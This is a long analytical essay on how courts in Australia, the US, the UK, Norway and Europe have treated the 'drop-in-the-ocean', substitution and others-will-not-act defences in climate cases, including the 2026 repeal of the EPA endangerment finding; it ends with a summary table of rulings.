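In 2019 a judge in New South Wales examined the argument in a case about the Rocky Hill coal project. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, Gloucester Resources proposed an open-cut mine that would produce 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. The state government refused permission, and the company appealed. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that the appeal was on the merits, so the judge could decide for himself whether the mine should open.

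The mine and the burning of its coal would have released about 38 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. If all of it were carbon dioxide, it would have caused about 0.00002°C of warming on the IPCC's central estimate. The climate scientist Will Steffen, who gave evidence against the mine, calculated that people could emit another 215 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 790 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and still have a 66 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The mine's emissions would have been about 0.005 per cent of that amount.

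Steffen nevertheless told the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales (2019) that the small share was no reason to approve the mine. He said world emissions come from many millions of separate sources, so solving the problem requires many separate reductions. Chief Judge Brian Preston agreed and held that it did not matter that the mine would produce only a small fraction of world emissions.

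The company also argued that Australia could meet its climate targets more cheaply in other ways. Its economist, Brian Fisher, estimated that preventing the mine would cost about a hundred times as much as the emissions cuts the federal government was already buying. The judge replied that the company had not offered to make any cheaper cuts itself. Accepting the argument would have meant approving a definite source of emissions because someone else might make unspecified cuts.

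The company predicted that steelmakers would buy their coal elsewhere. Preston found no proof that new mines would open in countries such as India or Indonesia to take Rocky Hill's place. He added that developed countries had promised under the climate treaties to lead in cutting emissions. He also reasoned that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because another developer might cause it.

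That last reason is not enough by itself, because it does not show that refusing the mine would help the climate. But the substitution argument is somewhat circular, so Preston's suspicion of it is reasonable. Suppose one company wants to open a mine in Australia and another in Indonesia, and each tells its government that the other will supply the customers if its own mine is refused. If both governments accept this, both mines open and neither has replaced the other.

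Another of Preston's findings is in tension with his rejection of substitution. The company had stressed that steelmakers needed its coking coal, which they use to turn iron ore into iron. He answered that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. If so, those mines would have replaced at least some of the coal lost by refusing the project. He could still doubt that they would replace all of it, or that anyone would open a new mine to do so, but his finding made it implausible that none would be replaced.

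The type of coal matters. Fisher said power stations can replace their coal with gas or renewables, whereas steelmakers have few alternatives to coking coal. If so, a higher price would reduce demand for coking coal only a little, and other mines would supply most of the missing coal. The objectors' analyst, Tim Buckley, thought new technology might remove the need for coking coal within the mine's life. He cited an International Energy Agency scenario in which demand fell by 39 per cent between 2016 and 2040. A consultant for the company expected seaborne demand to rise from 300 million to 370 million tonnes by 2035. The fraction for one mine thus depended partly on which future the court thought more likely.

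Preston refused permission mainly because of the damage the mine would do to the landscape and the nearby town, with climate change as a further reason. He would probably have refused it even if he had accepted that other mines would fully replace its coal. *After the (coal) dust settles* (Thomas, Bateman and Reid, 2019) argues that the ruling's wider significance lies in its treatment of social impacts.

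### Courts that could only check the government's reasoning

An Australian court had accepted the opposite finding three years earlier. In *Coast and Country v Smith* (2016), objectors challenged the Alpha project in Queensland, which was designed to produce up to 30 million tonnes of coal a year. The state's Land Court had found that power stations would burn the same amount of coal and cause at least as much pollution whether or not the mine opened. The Queensland Court of Appeal, which was reviewing the decision for legal errors, left this finding in place because the Land Court had evidence for it.

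Preston did not have to disagree with those judges about the law, because he was deciding the facts on the evidence before him, while they were asking whether another tribunal had been entitled to its conclusion. The outcome can therefore change with the evidence. In 2022 the Land Court recommended refusing Waratah Coal's proposal for another mine in the same coal basin, because the evidence at that hearing did not persuade it that the mine would make no difference to emissions.

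The "Living Wonders" appeal of 2024 was also a review for legal errors. The Environment Council of Central Queensland, a conservation group, had asked the federal environment minister to reconsider how she assessed extensions to two coal mines, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. Under Australia's main environmental statute, a mine's indirect effects count only if the mine is a "substantial cause" of them. The minister concluded that neither extension was a substantial cause of climate damage to protected species and places, because she thought each would add very little to world emissions and other coal would probably take its place.

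The Full Federal Court held that she was entitled to reach this conclusion, but did not find that her prediction about the coal market was correct. The statute's wording also helped her, because even if some of the extra coal did not replace other coal, she could still call its effect insubstantial. The small-share and substitution arguments supported each other here, but each would have been weaker under a law whose only test was whether a mine contributes to climate change.

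American judges also defer to officials, but in *WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management* (2017) a federal appeals court rejected an unsupported assumption. The Bureau, which manages coal on federal land, had leased four areas in Wyoming containing about two billion tons of coal. Federal law required it to compare granting the leases with granting none. It claimed total emissions would be about the same either way, because power stations would buy coal elsewhere.

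The court found no data to support this claim and called the assumption irrational because it conflicted with basic principles of supply and demand. Coal from this part of Wyoming was cheap, and if power companies had to pay more for a replacement, some would switch to other fuels. The assumption also made the legally required comparison pointless, since the Bureau had treated both options as identical before comparing them. The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

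The Queensland and American rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Land Court had heard evidence about a particular market, whereas the Bureau had asserted an outcome that economists would expect only in unusual conditions. *Best Practices for Substitution Analysis* (2023), a policy brief, draws the general lesson that agencies must not treat demand as fixed. Its example is a gas-fired power plant that the US Department of Agriculture expected to reduce emissions, reasoning that blocking the plant would increase pollution elsewhere.

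Hasselman and Erickson describe a related problem. Agencies often compare a project with an imagined future without it and focus on the net difference in emissions. This is sound in principle, because a project's effect on the climate is a net effect. But nobody can observe the imagined future, so an agency can make any project look harmless by assuming that other producers would replace nearly all of its output. An honest analysis would give the project's total emissions first, then show how the net figure changes under different assumptions.

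American courts may now have fewer chances to require this. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway for crude oil in Utah, the US Supreme Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the wells and refineries at either end of the line. It also told judges to defer more to agencies' choices. An agency that leases coal could now say that the power stations that burn it are separate projects. If a court agreed, the agency would not have to count their emissions or claim that other coal would replace its own.

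### Finch: counting the emissions before approval

Courts in the United Kingdom have approached the question by asking what a planning authority must know before it decides. A developer wanted to keep two oil wells and drill four more at Horse Hill, in Surrey. Its environmental report covered the greenhouse gases from the site but left out those from burning the oil, and the county council accepted this. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the permission. The judges ruled in her favour by three to two, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (2025) recounts.

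Lord Leggatt gave the majority's reasons in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). All sides agreed that customers would inevitably burn the oil from the proposed wells and that this would have a significant effect on the climate. The law required an assessment of a project's direct and indirect effects, and he thought it plain that these included the emissions from burning the oil, even though it would first be refined and sold to motorists.

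He wrote at the start of the judgment that leaving oil in the ground in one place does not lead to a matching increase in production elsewhere, and he cited the UN estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. The developer expected to produce about 3.3 million tonnes of oil over 20 years, and burning it would release roughly ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the UN estimate, two to six million tonnes would be a net addition to world emissions. The judgment did not depend on the exact number, because even the low estimate was well above zero.

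Leggatt also explained why his reasoning would not require every manufacturer to assess everything its customers do. Steel can end up in many products, and nobody approving a steelworks could say which ones or how much they would emit. The majority's test relies on oil having essentially one use, which makes it nearly certain that oil from a well will be burned and release emissions. A product with many possible uses might therefore fall outside the test.

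The two dissenting judges thought emissions from burning fuel were better addressed in national policy than in a local planning decision. The majority answered that if a county council could not assess them properly, the government should set up a procedure that could. But the authority only has to assess and consider the emissions. It may then approve the well even if it expects serious harm.

*Finch* soon affected West Cumbria Mining, which had intervened in the case. The company planned a coking-coal mine near Whitehaven, in north-west England, and said its coal would replace American coal without a net increase in emissions. In September 2024 the High Court quashed the planning permission, holding that the assumption of no net increase was legally flawed. A developer can still make such a claim, but it must include the emissions and its evidence of substitution in the environmental assessment,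 where opponents can question them.

Mayer (2025), in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, finds that most national courts, like the court in *Finch*, have required authorities to assess indirect emissions that were likely to be significant. Ordering a complete assessment is a more modest task for a court than the one he criticised in *Urgenda*, because the court does not have to decide how far emissions must fall.

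### Norway's exports and the 2026 judgment

Norway exports nearly all of its oil and gas, so the emissions from burning them are counted mainly in other countries. In 2016 campaigners challenged new exploration licences in the Barents Sea. The Norwegian Supreme Court rejected their case in 2020 and said the net effect of emissions abroad was complicated and disputed because it depended on the world market. Norwegian oil might displace other oil, and Norwegian gas might displace coal.

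The campaigners then took Norway to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025, the court found no violation of the right to private and family life. But it held that before a state approves oil or gas production, it must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including those outside its borders. Norway had postponed this assessment from the licensing stage to the later decision on each field, and the court accepted the delay because the state could still refuse production at that point.

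Under the ruling, uncertainty about the market no longer justifies leaving the emissions out. But the ruling does not settle how much of the fuel other producers would have supplied. A government can therefore count all the carbon in a field and still make the substitution argument, that other producers' fuel would have caused some of those emissions anyway.

Greenpeace Nordic and Natur og Ungdom, a youth environmental group, had meanwhile sued over three developments in the North Sea. The Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025) had to decide whether the authorities had sufficiently investigated the effects of emissions from burning the oil and gas, and whether any failure to do so invalidated the approvals. The EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Norway, had already advised that an assessment must include these emissions, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's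 *New EFTA Court judgment*.

On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian Supreme Court (Høyesterett) declared the approvals of Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil invalid. Its summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), sets out what the authorities must assess.

| Question | What the court held |
|---|---|
| Emissions from burning a field's oil and gas | The authorities must assess them, along with their effect on global warming (unanimous) |
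| Emissions from other existing and approved Norwegian fields | The authorities must consider them together with the new field's (6 votes to 5) |
| Compatibility with Norway's climate obligations | The authorities must assess it (unanimous) |
| Comparison with the remaining carbon budget | Not required (unanimous) |
| Specific consequences of the expected warming | Not required (unanimous) |

The government later assessed the emissions from burning each field's oil and gas and chose not to reverse its approvals. The five dissenting judges thought this had corrected the original mistake. The narrow majority disagreed because the government had not considered the total emissions from all of Norway's fields.

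The majority weakened the small-share argument by making the government look at the combined effect of its own decisions, though it did not say that any level of emissions was too high. Suppose a country has 100 fields, each of which would cause 0.00002°C of warming. A minister who reads about one field at a time will see a negligible number 100 times, although together the fields would cause 0.002°C. Bjartnes, a Norwegian climate commentator, argues in *Klimadommen* (2026) that the clearest way to comply would be a complete account of Norwegian oil and gas emissions across all three scopes. The same total could go into the papers for every new field.

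The requirements in the summary leave open how the ministry should treat net effects. The ministry must report the warming from burning the oil and gas, but it may also want to estimate how much other producers would have supplied instead. If it reported only the net figure, it could make even a long list of fields look harmless by assuming that other countries would replace most of the fuel. Reporting the total next to the net figure, with the assumptions that connect them, would prevent this.

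Fergus Green of University College London welcomed the judgment the day it was issued, saying that it rejected the view of exported fuel as "someone else's climate problem" (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). Two weeks later he was more critical. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026), he found both advances and setbacks when he measured the court's requirements against the purpose of the EU directive on environmental assessments, which is to make decisions transparent and democratically accountable. The same standard is useful for claims about substitution, since the public cannot question a market forecast that officials have hidden inside a single net figure.

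Verfassungsblog's *The Great Norwegian Reset* (2026) presents the judgment as a way to discipline an oil state's decisions while strengthening democratic choice. The judgment's immediate effect is small. Breidablikk and Tyrving are already producing, and Yggdrasil is due to start in 2027. The oil companies were not parties to the case, so their permits do not lapse automatically, but the ministry must reconsider the approvals. Bjartnes stresses in *Aasland kan fortsatt «utvikle, ikke avvikle»* (2026) that parliament can continue to expand production. The law professor Christina Voigt told Energi og Klima that it was now equally possible that the state would approve new fields or refuse them.

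### Who has to prove substitution

The outcome depends largely on which side has to supply the missing evidence. The Rocky Hill company wanted a permit and could not prove its prediction about other mines. The American Bureau had to support its analysis with data because the law required it to make an informed decision. In Queensland, by contrast, the objectors had to identify a legal error in a factual finding that already favoured the mine. In The Hague, Milieudefensie similarly had to show that an order against Shell would achieve something.

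Courts have good reason to make the party that asserts perfect substitution prove it. Companies and energy ministries usually know more about their markets than residents do, and they have the money to model them. A court can also sensibly start from the economic expectation that other producers will normally replace some of the withheld fuel and customers will go without the rest. A party that claims complete replacement, or none, should explain why the market in question is unusual.

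Such a rule would still require judgment about individual markets. The UN range is for oil over the longer term, so a court cannot use it to predict how steelmakers will respond to the loss of one coking-coal mine. An applicant with good evidence might show that others would replace 90 per cent of its output. The remaining 10 per cent would still raise emissions, so a law whose test is whether the project contributes to climate change would cover it. Under a test such as Australia's "substantial cause", however, the applicant could concede this increase but argue that it was too small to count.

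## The United States: Massachusetts v EPA, Held v Montana and the endangerment finding

Companies and governments seeking approval for a coal mine or oil field usually raise the drop-in-the-ocean defence while a court is reviewing the decision. In US federal courts, the defence can end a case before any review begins, because claimants must first show redressability, meaning that a win would probably help them. In Massachusetts v EPA (2007), the Supreme Court held that limiting vehicle emissions would help enough to meet this requirement. Lower federal courts have since dismissed climate cases for failing to meet it. In February 2026, the federal government used the same argument to help justify repealing its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

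### The case for regulating car emissions

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards for new vehicles if it judges that their emissions "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 the agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, saying that the Act did not cover them and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did.

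One of EPA's reasons for not regulating emissions was that acting alone might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut theirs. In *Neubauer*, the German Constitutional Court later raised the opposite concern, that a rich country doing too little would give others a reason to hold back. Neither prediction is obviously wrong (a negotiator may, for instance, want to keep a concession in reserve), but a court would need evidence before relying on either.

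Massachusetts and other states challenged the refusal. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the courts interpret to mean that a claimant must show a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable decision would redress the injury. The last requirement resembles the European court's real-prospect test, but in the United States it determines whether the court may hear the case. Massachusetts claimed the loss of its coastal land to the rising sea as its injury.

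EPA replied that vehicles contributed too little to this loss for the states to sue over it. It also made the others-will-not-act argument, saying that growing emissions in developing countries, particularly China and India, would probably offset any American cut. EPA did not suggest that cleaner American cars would cause China to emit more.

### A large problem and a small step

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the states. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, rejected EPA's assumption that nobody could go to court over a small, incremental step. Agencies and legislatures rarely solve a huge problem all at once, he wrote, but "whittle away" at it over time. If claimants had to show that a regulation would solve the whole problem, they could hardly ever challenge a failure to regulate.

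The majority also denied that the step was small. The American transport sector had emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6 per cent of the world total. On its own, it would have been the world's third-largest emitter, behind the European Union and China. On the IPCC's central estimate, one year of those emissions adds about 0.0008°C of warming.

The majority accepted that regulating vehicles would not reverse global warming, but said that regulation could slow or reduce the warming. A cut in American emissions would slow the growth of world emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". The justices also pointed out that EPA supported voluntary emissions cuts, which made little sense if cuts had no effect. The Hague Court of Appeal later reasoned similarly about Shell's own targets for its customers' emissions.

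The Supreme Court described the risk of catastrophic harm as remote but real, and found that regulation would reduce it "to some extent". In a footnote, it quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a claimant must show. This reasoning does not require every tonne to do measurable damage. Like the real-prospect test, it could also apply to a harm with an unknown threshold.

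Two features of the case make it harder for other claimants to rely on. First, the majority said that states such as Massachusetts deserve "special solicitude" when they sue to protect their territory. Second, Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge EPA's refusal, and a claimant with such a right needs to show only some possibility that a ruling would make the agency reconsider. The majority said that Massachusetts had met even the most demanding standards, but judges have since disagreed about how much these two features mattered.

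The states won a ruling that EPA had to decide whether greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to dangerous climate change, or give a reason based on the Clean Air Act for not deciding. The Court did not order EPA to regulate those gases.

### Chief Justice Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, did not dispute that climate change might be a crisis. He thought that Congress and the President should deal with it, and that the majority had relaxed the rules on standing (the right to sue) so that Massachusetts could bring its case. He argued that nothing in the Clean Air Act gave states more right to sue than anyone else. The 1907 precedent for treating states differently, about copper works in Tennessee that were damaging forests and crops in Georgia, concerned in his view the remedies available to a state rather than standing.

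Roberts's main objection was that the majority switched between two injuries. Massachusetts had relied on the loss of particular coastal land to show a concrete injury, so in his view it had to show that EPA's inaction was causing that loss and that vehicle standards would probably prevent it. He thought the majority had used the seriousness of global warming in general to make up for the lack of such proof.

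Roberts found the evidence of land loss weak. One of the states' experts predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model used to map the coast had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum observed error of 70. The land around Boston was also sinking for reasons unrelated to the climate. He considered a loss predicted over a century, from a series of uncertain estimates, too remote to count as imminent.

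Roberts also argued that the emissions at stake were smaller than the majority's figure suggested. American vehicles produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide but only 4 per cent of all greenhouse gases, and because the Act covered only new vehicles, standards could remove only a fraction of that 4 per cent. Other countries' emissions would continue to change, and nobody could trace the remaining effect to a particular piece of shoreline. He recalled the rhyme about a kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and said that a conceivable chain of events did not make a remedy likely.

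He also compared the ruling to a 1973 case in which law students challenged railway freight charges, arguing that higher charges would discourage recycling and so leave more litter in the parks they used. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes him calling that case the "previous high-water mark of diluted standing requirements".

The dissent would be persuasive if a claimant had to show that a ruling would save an identifiable piece of land, but redressability requires only partial relief, and coastlines flood gradually. On a beach that rises one metre for every hundred metres inland, each centimetre of sea-level rise floods about a metre of sand. A state with a long coastline therefore benefits from even a small reduction in sea-level rise, although nobody could say in advance which land it would save. Roberts's concern about the role of courts is harder to answer, because almost anyone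 could describe an injury from climate change in this way.

### Washington's refineries and the limits of the 2007 ruling

In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted the defence for a much smaller group of emitters. Environmental groups wanted Washington State's environmental agencies to regulate greenhouse gases from the state's five oil refineries. In *Wash. Envtl. Council v. Bellon*, Judge Smith (2013) assumed for the sake of argument that the groups' members had been injured, but held that they lacked standing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), the court found the causal link between the agencies' inaction and the members' local injuries too attenuated.

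The judges distinguished the 2007 case partly because private groups were suing this time, and partly because five refineries emitted far less than all the vehicles in the United States. They were right about the scale, but the 2007 majority had said that courts can review small steps towards solving a large problem, and regulating five refineries is such a step. If the size of the step decides who can sue, regulators can avoid review by dealing with each small group of emitters separately. The Norwegian Supreme Court later addressed a similar problem by requiring ministers to consider emissions from all the country's oil and gas fields together.

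Some Ninth Circuit judges shared this concern. When the court refused to rehear the case in 2014, Judge Ronald Gould dissented, joined by two colleagues. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he called the ruling "overbroad" and warned that it would prevent citizens from bringing climate cases under the Clean Air Act. In his view, the 2007 judgment did not reserve such cases for states.

### Juliana: the limits of a court's power

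In *Juliana v United States*, the federal government could not plausibly claim that its share of emissions was tiny. Twenty-one young people argued that it had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels for decades despite knowing the dangers. They asked for a court order requiring it to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess carbon dioxide. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, by two votes to one, ordered the case dismissed.

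The majority accepted that some claimants had suffered concrete injuries. It also thought they had enough evidence on causation for a trial, since the United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012. The case failed on redressability, for two reasons.

The judges doubted that the order would do enough for the claimants, whose own experts said that solving the problem required transforming the energy system. But they based their decision on the limits of their own power. Even if an order would help, they held, federal judges cannot design a plan for that transformation or supervise it for decades, because the choices involved belong to Congress and the President.

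Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She thought it was enough that an order could perceptibly slow climate change, as the Supreme Court had said of vehicle standards in Massachusetts v EPA. The majority answered that the more lenient test in that case applied to Massachusetts's procedural right, whereas the young people were claiming a right to a particular result. The Supreme Court declined to hear the young people's case in March 2025.

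*Juliana* is only a partial success for the drop-in-the-ocean defence, because the majority's main reason would apply even if an American plan could stop global warming by itself. The ruling also puts claimants in a difficult position, since a court may find that a modest request would achieve too little and that an ambitious one exceeds its powers. Massachusetts avoided this problem by asking for a decision that an Act of Congress already required.

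### Held v Montana: a state constitutional right

Young claimants did better in Montana's state courts. The state's constitution gives everyone a right to a "clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain and improve it. But a state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions and their effects on the climate when reviewing projects such as coal mines and power stations. Sixteen young people challenged the law and won at trial in August 2023.

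On appeal, the state argued that Montana's emissions were too small to matter and that striking down the law would not change the climate. The Montana Supreme Court rejected this 6–1 in December 2024. It held that the constitutional right includes a stable climate system, and that the people who wrote the constitution in 1972 had wanted to prevent environmental harm. It also held that the state could not excuse its own conduct by pointing to everyone else's, which it compared to jumping off a bridge because others are doing it.

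In Held v Montana, the court was protecting a right that the claimants held against the state, and it could end the violation of that right by striking down the law. If the injury had been a warmer climate, striking down one state law would have relieved very little of it. The trial judge had also found that Montana's emissions were significant, so the state would have had trouble with the small-share argument on the facts too.

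State courts have more freedom here because Article III binds only federal courts. Each state decides who may sue under its own law. Like federal courts, Montana's courts require an injury that a court can alleviate, but they can interpret this requirement in light of the state constitution. The federal Constitution contains no express right to a healthy environment, and neither do most state constitutions, so claimants elsewhere cannot simply repeat the argument.

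The remedy was also much more modest than the one in *Juliana*. It allowed officials to consider a project's emissions again but did not require them to refuse the project. The dissenting judge, Jim Rice, thought the claimants should have challenged a particular project and had shown no injury different from the general public's. His first point has some force, since nobody could say which mine or power station the ruling would affect. But the law applied to every review, and challenging projects one at a time would have let the state argue each time that the project was too small to matter.

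### How EPA repealed the endangerment finding

After losing in the Supreme Court, EPA decided in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. It estimated the vehicles' share at 4.3 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions. The agency acknowledged that it would usually require a larger contribution, but said that for a global problem "contributors must do their part" even if their percentages are small. The Dutch courts later applied the same principle of partial responsibility in *Urgenda*. EPA's endangerment finding was the legal basis for all its later greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

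EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) reversed that position. EPA published the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 18 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 April. It withdraws the finding and repeals the greenhouse gas standards for cars, vans and lorries.

EPA gives three main grounds and says each is enough by itself. The first is that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The second is that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question as important as the country's response to climate change. The third is futility, for which EPA relies directly on the small-share argument. It says that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from new and existing road vehicles in the United States would barely change the world's temperature or sea level.

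To support this, EPA used climate models to compare a baseline with a scenario in which those emissions stopped. It also estimated the effect of a 50 per cent cut, because standards reduce emissions without eliminating them.

| Effect by the given year | Rise projected from 2027 | Avoided if US vehicle emissions ended | Avoided if they fell by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 2050 | 0.53°C | 0.013°C | 0.007°C |
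| Temperature, 2100 | 1.28°C | 0.037°C | 0.019°C |
| Sea level, 2050 | 12.4 cm | 0.09 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Sea level, 2100 | 69.5 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

One passage of the rule puts the effect by 2100 at 0.013°C, but this appears to be a slip, since the rule's summary and modelling results both give 0.037°C.

EPA concludes that, under the Act, emissions do not "contribute" to the danger if eliminating them would not materially reduce it. It also concludes that even if the Act does allow the standards, imposing trillions of dollars in costs for so little benefit would be unreasonable.

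### Is 0.037°C too little to matter?

The rule makes the small-share argument in an unusually pure form. EPA does not claim that other countries would burn the petrol Americans saved, and it assumes in its calculation that the emissions would disappear completely. Its figures are also much larger than those in the European cases. If the Netherlands made the largest cut in dispute in *Urgenda* every year from 2027 to 2100, it would avoid about 0.0016°C of warming on the IPCC's central estimate. EPA's figure for American vehicles is more than twenty times that.

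EPA puts 0.037°C at about 3 per cent of the warming it projects between 2027 and 2100, so about 35 sources of that size would account for all of it. The party responsible for each source could then call its share immaterial, which is the evasion problem from *Urgenda*.

EPA compares its figure with the 0.14°C variation in global temperature between 2016 and 2025, which is almost four times as large. This shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but not that it would be harmless. A one-centimetre rise in sea level is smaller than most waves, but it lifts every wave that reaches the shore. With the 1.4-centimetre rise in EPA's table, a gently sloping beach would lose about 1.4 metres of sand, the kind of loss that Massachusetts complained of in 2007.

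The agency also relies on the *de minimis* rule. It cites cases in which courts accepted thresholds of 1 per cent or more, including one that spared states further cuts if they contributed less than 1 per cent to another state's air pollution problem. It puts the effect of halving vehicle emissions at about 1 per cent of projected warming, but on its own figures for 2100 the effect is closer to 1.5 per cent of the rise from 2027. In any case, a percentage alone cannot show that an effect is trivial, because 1 per cent of a global danger is far more harm than 1 per cent of a minor nuisance.

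EPA's reading of "contribute" is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which covers emissions that "cause, or contribute to" pollution. People normally use "contribute" for something that adds to a result without determining it. The 2007 majority said that "judged by any standard" American vehicle emissions made a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations. EPA can answer that the justices said this when deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, and left the agency to decide whether the emissions met the test in the Act. A court could accept that distinction, but it would have to explain why a contribution that was meaningful for the purpose of standing is negligible under the Act.

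The argument about cost is stronger, because a regulation can have a real benefit and still cost too much. But judging that requires an estimate of what the benefit is worth. Suppose each degree of warming costs the world $1 trillion a year and the damage rises in proportion to temperature. Avoiding 0.037°C would then save $37 billion a year. EPA might reply that much of this benefit would go to other countries, or that the standards would avoid only part of the warming. Those would be legitimate points in a cost-benefit analysis. EPA prepared one but says it did not rely on it for any part of the decision.

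### Scientific and legal replies

Opponents object that EPA presented a scientific judgement as a reading of the law. In *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard Law School analysis, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out that EPA dropped its proposal to reject the endangerment finding on scientific grounds, yet still relies on a scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are insignificant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* makes the same criticism and calls the claim of no material impact unfounded.

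The criticism is right about how the argument works. The models can estimate 0.037°C, but neither they nor the text of the Act can show that this is too little to endanger anyone. To show that, EPA would need evidence of how the extra warming affects people's health, crops and property. In the rule, EPA uses temperature and sea level as stand-ins for these effects and admits that they are imperfect.

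Other scientific replies concern the danger itself. NRDC's *The EPA Doubles Down on Science Denial to Undo Climate Protections*, from an American environmental group, cites a 2025 review in which the National Academy of Sciences found that scientific support for the endangerment finding had grown stronger. In the final rule, however, the EPA argues that regulating vehicles would make too little difference, not that climate change is harmless, and it leaves the scientific debate unresolved. A court could therefore accept everything in the Academy's review and still have to rule on futility.

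The futility analysis also faces a procedural objection. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to disclose the basis of a proposed rule so that the public can comment on it, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) says the analysis did not exist during the comment period. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, has published a petition asking the agency to reconsider the rule because the new technical analysis is "fatally flawed". EPA says it did the modelling in response to comments, some of which contained similar estimates. If a court upheld the procedural objection, EPA could publish the analysis and invite comments, so the objection might only delay the futility argument.

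### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review the rule. Menton (2026), a commentator who supports the repeal, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that the first challenger went to court on the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and that dozens of others followed. Menton adds that on 22 April the judges set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments.

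On 29 July about 20 states, several large cities and some environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their complaint that the agency replaced the basis of its futility argument after the public could no longer comment. He suspects the challengers of trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. Watts Up With That?, a website critical of climate policy, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the court had still set no timetable for the main arguments by mid-August. The court does not appear to have ruled on the repeal by early December 2026.

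The challengers may find it easier to get a ruling on the small-share argument than the claimants in *Bellon* did, because several challengers are states and the Act expressly allows this kind of review. Federal judges can reject an agency's unsupported assumptions, as an appeals court did in *WildEarth Guardians*, but here EPA has published its modelling and the dispute is mainly over what the results mean. To restore the finding and the standards, the challengers must defeat every ground that EPA offers. The court could uphold the repeal on the ground that the Act covers only local and regional pollution, without deciding whether 0.037°C matters.

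### Suncor v Boulder and claims against single producers

The Supreme Court may decide whether people can sue individual oil companies over climate damage at all. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Suncor Energy and Exxon Mobil under state law. The companies want the justices to block the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court hears case today on energy companies' bid*, 2026). Kusnetz says in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

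The companies argue that federal law bars state-law claims over the effects of worldwide emissions. If the justices agree, such claims could fail however large a company's share of those emissions is. If they reject that argument and let the case continue, Colorado's courts would still have to decide whether two producers among many contributed enough to Boulder's losses to be liable for them. The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026, and, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026), a decision was not expected for several months.

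## Which of the courts' reasons hold for AI developers

Whether the drop-in-the-ocean defence works depends on which of its three arguments a defendant makes and what the court has to decide at that stage of the case.

| Case | Argument | Question before the court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts v EPA (2007) | Small share, others will not act | Right to sue | Rejected |
| Bellon (2013) | Small share | Right to sue | Accepted |
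| Coast and Country (2016) | Substitution | Review of a coal-mine decision | Finding left in place |
| WildEarth Guardians (2017) | Substitution | Review of coal leases | Rejected for lack of evidence |
| Gloucester Resources (2019) | Small share, substitution | Whether to permit a mine | Rejected |
| Urgenda (2019) | All three | Right to sue, duty | Rejected, substitution for lack of evidence |
| Neubauer (2021) | Small share, others will not act | Duty | Rejected |
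| KlimaSeniorinnen (2024) | Small share, others will not act | Duty, causation | Rejected |
| Living Wonders (2024) | Small share, substitution | Review of two mine extensions | Minister's view left in place |
| Shell appeal (2024) | Small share | Duty | Rejected |
| Shell appeal (2024) | Substitution | Remedy | Accepted for Scope 3 |
| Held v Montana (2024) | Small share, others will not act | Right to sue | Rejected |
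| RWE (2025) | Small share | Causation | Rejected, though the claim failed |
| Pabai (2025) | Small share | Causation | Accepted |
| Holcim (2025) | Small share, substitution | Whether to hear the case | Rejected, under appeal |
| TotalEnergies (2026) | Small share | Duty | Rejected, under appeal |

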